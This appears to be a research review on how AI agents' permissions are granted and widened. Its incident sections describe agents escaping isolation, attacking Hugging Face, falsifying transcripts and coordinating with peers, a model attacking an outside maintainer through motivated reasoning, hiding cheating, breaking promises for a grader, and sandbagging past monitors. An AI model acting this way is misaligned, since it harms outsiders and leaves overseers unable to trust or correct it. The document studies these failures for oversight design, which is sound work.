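Auto mode checks delegated work twice, and the second check is weaker. The first can block the task before the helper starts. Anthropic designed the second, which runs when the helper reports back, only to add a warning to the results. By then, any harmful action that the reviewer missed has already happened.

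A check made when the main agent delegates a task can also miss a limit that the agent leaves out. If a developer asked for no changes to the database and the main agent tells a helper to "finish the login page", the task looks harmless. The helper may then change the database without having received the restriction. Passing on the developer's original message would help, and denying the helper access to the database would prevent the change.

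### Screens that favour broad permissions

Some agents use websites and apps through the same screens as people, so they may have to answer permission requests themselves. A request to share one photo, for instance, might offer a choice between that photo and the whole library. Companies can highlight the broad option or preselect it. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how these designs affect agents.

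VAD-Bench has 770 versions of seven tasks. The versions of each task differ in screen design but offer the same permissions. The table shows how often three models granted only the access they needed on tasks with one permission.

| Screen design | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| Broad option highlighted | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| Broad option selected in advance | 38% | 12% | 46% |
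| Both | 26% | 12% | 40% |

With both cues, the models still completed 98% to 100% of the tasks, so a test of task success alone would have missed the problem. Preselecting the narrowest option had the opposite effect on permissions, but it sometimes disrupted the work. With this design, Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose correctly 96% of the time but finished only 64% of its tasks.

Telling the models to grant as little access as possible helped only partly. With both cues, correct choices rose to 68%, 22% and 56%. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the agent copy the options as text for a second instance of the same model, which judged them without seeing the screen. If the two disagreed, both reconsidered, and the second made the final decision. Correct choices rose to between 96% and 100%, with little or no loss in completed tasks.

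The method was much less reliable on tasks with two permissions. When the screen preselected the broad options, GPT6-Luna finished every task with the right permissions, but Qwen3.5-9B never did. Qwen3.5-9B never did so on the neutral screen either, with or without the second check, so the screen's design was only part of its difficulty.

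## Could an agent game the tests and checks that set its permissions?

Agents have already tried to fool the software that scores them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, mainly to learn how a test graded their work. Experiments show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes its grader rewards. There is much less evidence that models deliberately fail capability tests to avoid restrictions.

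| Kind of gaming | Happened unprompted | Produced in experiments | Still an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route that a check doesn't cover | Agents got past their isolation and falsified some records of their own actions | Several models attacked targets outside their task in simulations | An agent would do this to change its own permissions |
| Looking more reliable | Agents tried to make cheating look like honest work | A model kept or broke promises depending on what it believed its grader rewarded | An agent would behave well until its permissions widened |
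| Looking weaker | A model spoiled an answer to hide that it had cheated | A model underperformed undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors | A model would fail tests to stay below a capability threshold |

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

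Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, the group worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. They therefore looked for ways to make a false success look genuine, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive.

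The isolation between agents failed first, then the protection around Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's record of the agents' actions was also unreliable in places, because about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained results an agent had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden falsifications.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. In their reasoning, they mentioned helping their "peers", and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. A permission scheme that keeps a separate record for each agent could miss this cooperation, since one agent's clean result may depend on what another did.

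In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool an automated scorer. That distinction offers little protection when software expands an agent's permissions based on automated scores.

The agents were also trying to raise their scores on a hacking test, where a high score can lead a developer to impose stricter safeguards. They therefore seem to have been pursuing a score rather than wider permissions. Their behaviour may not be typical of released agents either, because most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and only roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, and they relied heavily on AI to read the material because there was so much of it.

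### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem the same month. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

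Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No technical limit enforced that scope. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Like the ExploitGym tasks, these had no apparent solution, in this case because AISI had misconfigured them (Cyber Daily). Agents may be less likely to exceed their scope on tasks they can finish, but ordinary work also includes impossible requests, such as a deployment that needs a password nobody has supplied.

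It isn't clear that Mythos 5 was gaming anything. In its reasoning, it described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access and stopped just before the attack. They then added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Finally, they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

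With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same inconsistency. In the main comparison of seven models, six often continued even though they answered, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models.

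Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never target an uninvolved person, so this person must be part of the exercise. In another, it took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favours conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

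These results make an interview a poor test of whether an agent will respect its limits. Pochampally's models also support this conclusion, because they asked permission less often in simulated work than in hypothetical cases. Invalid reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made the action look acceptable. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from auto mode's reviewer.

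Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four tried in at most 1% of runs, and two of them, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

A low attack rate can have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it reasoned that an attack was harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. So GPT-5.5's clean record is weak evidence about what it would do if an attack were easier.

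### Good behaviour for the grader's sake

An agent can earn a good record because it follows the developer's wishes or because it has learned to do what its grader rewards. The grader can be a program that scores it in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor in everyday use. These two reasons are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what models believed. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards.

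In one example, researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

For the main measurement, they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor that they wouldn't use a restricted tool, in tasks they could finish only with that tool. If *f* stands for breaking the promise to finish the task, the measure is:

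grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the leadership doesn't − rate of *f* when the leadership wants *f* and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates for an early and a late stage of o3's training.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
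|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If a developer watched the late version only when it believed honesty was rewarded, they would see it keep its promise 91% of the time. They could infer very little from that record about how it would behave under a different grader.

Some evidence suggests that the method works. When researchers at Redwood Research trained another model to cheat on tests, its gap on a choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. But all the versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't show how often a released model behaves this way. Models can also game the measurement. Some recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they thought graders would reward that.

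None of this shows an agent behaving well to gain wider permissions and misuse them later. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval for its own sake, or as a means to avoid modification or gain influence. The second motive would be more worrying in an agent whose permissions grow with its record, but their measurement doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When a model suspects a test

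A model that suspects it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may do things it would avoid in real work, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it thinks someone is judging its conduct, it may behave unusually well and look safer than it is.

Models' suspicion that they were being tested may have raised some attack rates in AISI's results and lowered others. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much the models had really improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports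 that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the drop.

Two tests of the same models can rank them in opposite orders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra did worse, at 32% against Sol's 7%. The tests measured different behaviour, and Astra may have recognised one or both as tests. A developer who relaxed Astra's permissions because of OpenAI's result would have reason to reconsider after seeing AISI's. OpenAI has since added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

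Suspicion of this kind has grown from one OpenAI model to the next. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in under 10% of runs, GPT-5.5 stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and Astra in 89%.

High attack rates are easier to interpret than low ones. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of its test runs, and an agent that does that needs close supervision whether or not it believed the runs were real. Opus 5.5's attack rate of 0% could reflect restraint, recognition of the test, or both, so a developer shouldn't assume the rate would also be 0% in unobserved work.

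### Failing a test on purpose

A model could avoid the restrictions that follow a capability threshold by deliberately doing badly on the test for it, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could underperform without being detected. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but there is no evidence that it does so without being pushed to. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there, so reading the reasoning is a weaker safeguard than before.

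At least one model has deliberately underperformed without being prompted to. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its cheating, and nothing suggests it was trying to stay below a threshold.

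Whether a model would sandbag to avoid restrictions depends on what it wants. A model that cares only about its score on the current task would try to do well, as the ExploitGym agents did. A model would fail on purpose only if it cared about what happens after the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. For instance, a model that wanted to be widely used might prefer a score low enough to escape restrictions.

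Scores can also be too low when a model isn't gaming the test. A model may refuse a dangerous-looking task that it could have completed, so OpenAI counts such refusals as successes in some of its capability tests to get a cautious upper estimate. A model may also run out of time or reach the limit on how much text it can process. In AISI's simulations, Opus 4.8 reached that text limit in 153 of 200 runs, and it might have gone further with a higher limit.

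A low capability score is best treated as a lower bound. Suppose a developer requires a virtual machine for any model that can complete half of a set of sandbox-escape tasks. If a model completes 60%, it has reached the threshold unless it cheated. But a model that completes 30% may be able to do more, so the developer needs other evidence before allowing it a weaker sandbox.

### Hidden tests, real use and hard limits

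Testers can vary their scenarios and disguise them as ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported tests that models couldn't reliably tell from real deployment, and found no confirmed sabotage. But even partial recognition can hide most of a problem. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will overstep in only 2% of the tests (20% × 10%), a fifth of the true rate.

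Testers may not know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question, but counting the suspicions in a model's reasoning could still miss many cases where it recognises a test.

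Real use provides evidence that doesn't depend on a convincing simulation. For example, the developer could inspect a random sample of the coding agent's pushes afterwards, without telling the agent which ones. If the agent can't predict which pushes will be inspected, its record on those should be a fair guide to the rest. The sample is a weaker guide if the agent assumes that someone checks every push and then moves to a job where it knows that nobody does. Models may also doubt that real work is real, although this seems rare. OpenAI found signs of such doubt in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

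Evidence from real use also depends on how good the records are and how well people search them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case because it left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. Few companies that use agents could afford a search of that size.

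METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst of them, preferably with independent researchers (The Decoder). That could help developers tell an agent that misread its task from one that tried to fool a scorer, but only after the incident.

Technical limits don't require anyone to guess an agent's motives. AISI now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and OpenAI tightened its own isolation in August. If AISI's network had blocked outside connections, Mythos 5 couldn't have contacted the maintainer. But the ExploitGym agents were supposed to be isolated, and a more capable model may find more gaps in its confinement.

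Technical limits can also protect the evidence that permissions depend on. In the running example, an agent that rewrites the failing test to always pass could collect 200 apparently clean pushes and qualify for wider permissions. The developer can prevent that by keeping a copy of the test where the agent can't edit it and running that copy before each push. The agent could still write code that passes the test without fixing the bug, so somebody would have to vary the test or read some of the changes.

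## What evidence supports a particular threshold?

Most thresholds for AI agents rest on judgement or convention, and none of the best-known ones is based on measured harm. Simple arithmetic can still show when a review is worthwhile and how long a clean record must be to count as useful evidence. A few dozen successful runs can justify looser permissions for actions that are easy to undo, but actions that could cause expensive or permanent damage would require a longer record than most agents will ever have.

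### When should an agent ask?

A review pays for itself if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of causing a loss *L*, so the expected loss without a review is *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *r* of harmful actions prevents that share of the loss. If each review costs *c*, the agent should ask when:

r × p × L > c

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even chance of harm, above which a review is worthwhile:

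p = c / (r × L)

Suppose a review takes 20 seconds of a developer's time at $90 an hour, which makes *c* $0.50, and a harmful action costs $10,000. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so with reviewers like them the break-even chance of harm is 0.50 / (0.136 × 10,000), or about 1 in 2,700. With a reviewer that catches 89%, as Claude Code's automated one did, it is about 1 in 17,800. Fewer actions are therefore worth sending to a poor reviewer, because each review costs the same but prevents less harm.

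The break-even chance also depends heavily on the loss.

| Loss from a harmful action | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (redoing a bad edit) | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 18 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 17,800 |
| $10 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 17.8 million |

Reviewers also block harmless actions. If *b* is the false-positive rate and *W* is the cost of each wrong block, the rule becomes:

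r × p × L > c + (1 − p) × b × W

The extra term matters most for automated reviewers, which cost little to run. If an automated review costs $0.01, the catch rate is 89% and the loss is $10,000, the break-even chance is 1 in 890,000. If a wrong block costs $5 and the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as auto mode did, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 300,000. At the 8.5% false-positive rate of auto mode's first stage alone, it would be about 1 in 20,000.

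The same arithmetic applies to adding a human review after an automated one. In Anthropic's experiment, the human review would have caught only another 0.57% of the dangerous commands. If *r* is 0.57%, the extra $0.50 review is worth its cost only if more than about 1 in 110 proposed actions is dangerous, though this figure is based on only six commands.

Mistakes can also spread when later work builds on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the expected cost per action:

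T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* is how quickly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when *h* is greater than the review cost *c*, and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the worked example, the best policy reviews about a fifth of actions when *h* is a third of *c*, and about 92% when *h* is four-fifths of *c*. These results come from a conceptual model with chosen values, and the formula assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action.

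The chance of harm is the hardest value to find in each of these formulas. A developer can time a review and estimate the cost of restoring a database, but few teams know whether their agent would wipe it once in 1,000 deployments or once in 100,000.

### Why more prompts can catch less

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If attention falls this way, every new prompt makes the others less effective.

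Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which 10 each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10,000 loss and 90 each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of the same loss. Reviewing one of the less risky actions seems worthwhile at a catch rate of 17%, because it costs $0.50 and prevents an expected $0.85 of losses. But suppose the catch rate falls to an average of 8% when the developer has to review all 100.

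| What the developer reviews | Catch rate | Losses prevented per day | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 riskiest actions | 17% | $170 | $5 |
| All 100 actions | 8% | $116 | $50 |

The extra 90 prompts cost $45 and let more harm through.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a similar effect using 125 coding-agent actions, many deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Software scored each action's risk and sent those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught everything at first, but after a set number of reviews, its catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

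| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue, so they show how extra review could backfire but not how often it does.

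Some field evidence suggests that people review agents' work less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

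Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, it would be reasonable to approve more of their work with fewer comments. The study also covered finished code, which people may review differently from permission prompts.

The burden of a review can also change when one person supervises several agents, because a question from one agent delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that could search for missing information, ask a person for it, or continue with other parts of their task. They proved that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone always puts the questions in the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that compared pairs of tasks had an average modelled cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.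 The model covers only requests for information and assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't include the risk of a careless approval. But it shows why a fixed rule such as "ask if the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 2,700" could be right for a single agent but no longer suitable when one person supervises ten.

### Permissions earned and lost

A developer can also change an agent's permissions as its record grows. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a design in which software scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each.

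| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Reading and listing only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Writing as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Running and modifying things, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score reaches the bottom of its current tier. An agent therefore needs a score of 76 to become trusted and loses that status at 71. This gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

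Safety also has its own minimum score. Without one, an agent that scored 50 for safety and 100 for everything else would have a total of 90, enough to count as trusted. The share of proposed actions that people reject limits the safety score, so a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70. This works only if people read the requests, because if they approve everything, the cap never lowers the score.

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) suggests a simpler record for security teams. It is a table in which each row covers one workflow and lists the agent's autonomy for each kind of action, the person accountable, the point where a person can step in, the remaining risk, and the events that reopen the decision. Every permission has an expiry date. In a summary for the training company SANS, Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. Its owner might reduce its autonomy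 if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model also reopens the decision.

The AWS and Zeltser designs both make it harder for an agent to gain authority than to lose it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) does the same for each of an agent's skills, requiring evidence and a person's authorisation for promotion but making demotion automatic. This makes sense because a delayed promotion usually wastes some time, while a delayed demotion can cause damage. But neither AWS nor Zeltser reports whether agents managed this way do less harm, so their designs aren't evidence that earned permissions work.

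Small choices in such a design can greatly affect how soon an agent is restricted. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives an agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, such as a blocked request, reduces the score by 30%, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Under the default settings, the agent loses permission to write after two anomalies in a row and goes into a sandbox after three. In tests of 23 settings, the number of anomalies needed to put the agent in the sandbox ranged from 1 to 10.

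Those defaults are lenient toward steady misbehaviour. A single anomaly lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and 79 normal results restore it. An agent that caused an anomaly after every 100 normal results would therefore never lose its permission to write. That may be fine if the anomalies are harmless blocked requests, but not if each one deletes a customer's file.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) found a different gap by simulation: a rule that responds to sudden drops can miss gradual ones. The paper's rule raises an agent's level after three good observations and lowers it immediately if a combined score for trust, stability and risk falls by more than 0.10 in one step. When performance dropped suddenly, this rule responded immediately, while a slower rule that also waited for three bad observations took two steps longer. When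 the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, the paper's rule reduced authority in only 4 of 100 simulated cases. Over a 20-step period, it left agents with more authority than their scores supported for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 steps, compared with about 10 under the slower rule.

Only a sudden drop can trigger a demotion, so an agent whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in ten equal steps would keep its level throughout. AWS's design avoids this by also comparing the score with a fixed minimum for each tier.

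### How many clean runs are enough?

A clean record can't prove that an agent never fails, but it can rule out high failure rates. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

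When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a perfect record over AWS's window of 50 actions only shows that the failure rate is probably below 6%. After the 200 clean pushes in the running example, the limit is 1.5%. If each failure costs $10,000, a 1.5% failure rate would mean an expected loss of $150 per push. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of failures would prevent about $20 of that loss, and the review costs $0.50, so 200 clean pushes aren't enough to show that review is no longer worthwhile.

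The agent needs about 8,000 clean runs to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 2,700, and about 53,000 to show that it is below 1 in 17,800. At 20 pushes per working day, 8,000 runs would take 400 working days, and the developer would probably have changed models several times by then. If every change of model resets the count, the agent may never qualify.

The calculation also assumes that checks catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a count of zero means little without a thorough search for harm. If checks catch only a share *r* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3 / (r × n). If they catch 13.6%, the number of runs needed for the same limit rises from 8,000 to about 60,000.

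A rule that grants a permission after a streak of successes is weaker still, because the agent can keep trying. An agent that fails once in every 100 pushes has only a 13% chance of completing a given 200 without a failure. But if the count restarts after each failure, the agent will reach 200 in a row after about 650 pushes on average. Counting failures over the whole record avoids this, since one failure then raises the number of runs needed to support a failure rate of at most 1 in 2,700 from about 8,000 to about 13,000.

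No realistic record is long enough to rule out a small but unacceptable chance of catastrophe. At a loss of $10 million and a catch rate of 89%, the break-even chance is 1 in 17.8 million, and ruling it out would take about 53 million clean runs. The tasks would also have to stay the same, but widening an agent's permissions changes them. A record of pushes to the agent's own branch doesn't show how it will behave once it can deploy to customers.

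Reducing the possible loss is often much easier. Zeltser suggests quarantining suspected phishing emails instead of deleting them, so that an administrator can restore them. If a change like this cuts the loss per mistake from $10,000 to $10, the break-even chance at a catch rate of 89% rises to about 1 in 18. Around 53 clean runs would then be enough, instead of 53,000.

### When 720 attempts count as 72

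The rule of three applies only to independent runs, but many tests repeat a small number of scenarios. For example, Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on each Claude model in auto mode came from 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 runs were independent, the attack success rate would probably be below 0.42%.

Ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to have similar results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction, in which *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* measures how closely their results match, from 0 to 1:

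effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

| Similarity of repeated attempts (*ρ*) | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

At the extreme where every repeat gives the same result as the first, each scenario counts as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. The test can't show which row is right, because *ρ* can't be estimated when every attempt fails. The cautious limit is therefore 4.2%, ten times the limit for a test with 720 different scenarios, and even it applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

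A developer's own records have the same problem. If 150 of the agent's 200 clean pushes were routine updates to one package, the record is weak evidence of how the agent will handle an unfamiliar task.

### How permissions widen in practice

Users widen permissions without making any of these calculations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

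Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they attempted harder tasks. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Watching works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but a person can rarely interrupt a command that deletes a database in a second.

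The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while a typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, and the number of times people stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

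Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The staff figures fit that view, but they measure completed work, and a more successful agent can still cause a rare disaster. The study didn't compare harm between users who loosened permissions and users who didn't.

It also looked at about a million tool calls by other companies' agents. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgments from limited context and tended to overstate human involvement. If the 0.8% is roughly right, a record of 8,000 actions without a failure would include only about 64 irreversible ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate for irreversible actions could still be as high as 4.7%.

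How much autonomy developers give their agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have little evidence for deciding when to grant more autonomy.

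Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy and sorted 175 answers into four groups, which could overlap.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right and checks it | 66% |
| Observable: shows what it is doing and why | 35% |
| Bounded: stays within permissions and other limits | 34% |
| Reversible: its mistakes can be contained or undone | 19% |

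At least one of three safeguards (limits, undo and logging) appeared in 59% of answers. These safeguards can often justify wider permissions sooner than reliability can. Limits and undo reduce the possible loss, and a good log makes it more likely that someone will notice a failure, so a clean record is stronger evidence that the agent hasn't failed.

### Where the numbers come from

A threshold could rest on measured harm, a trade-off tuned with test results, expert judgement or convention. The table sorts some current and proposed numerical thresholds by which of these they rest on.

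| Threshold | Use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session | Claude Code stops and asks a person | Convention; Anthropic gives no reason for the numbers |
| Two-stage check with 0.4% false positives and 17% misses | Auto mode decides what to block | Trade-off informed by tests on real tool calls |
| Scores of 0.50, 1.20 and 1.80 | ClawSentry rates an action's risk | Expert judgement; tests cover the system as a whole |
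| Scores of 40, 70 and 90 over 50 actions | AWS promotes or demotes an agent | Convention, offered as a starting template |
| 30% loss of trust per anomaly | *AGENTCAP* restricts an agent | Expert judgement, with tests of other settings |
| Three good observations or a fall of 0.10 | Shihab and colleagues change an agent's level | Expert judgement; they say the values aren't calibrated |
| Two legitimate emails removed in a quarter | Zeltser's example of a reason to reduce autonomy | Expert judgement about acceptable losses |
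| High and Critical | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model | Expert judgement about severe harm, applied with ability tests |

Auto mode's two-stage check has the best support in the table, because Anthropic measured how many harmless calls and how much overreach each version would block. But Anthropic counted every miss in those tests equally, whether the action would have cost $10 or $10 million.

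Anthropic doesn't explain its denial limits, but a simple calculation gives them some support. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls on average before reaching 20 wrong denials, so the limits should rarely interrupt ordinary work. Wrong denials may cluster, though, when the reviewer misunderstands a whole task. The calculation also doesn't show how much harm an agent can do before it reaches the limit. Codex uses a different limit, 10 denials in the last 50 reviews, which suggests that no number is obviously correct.

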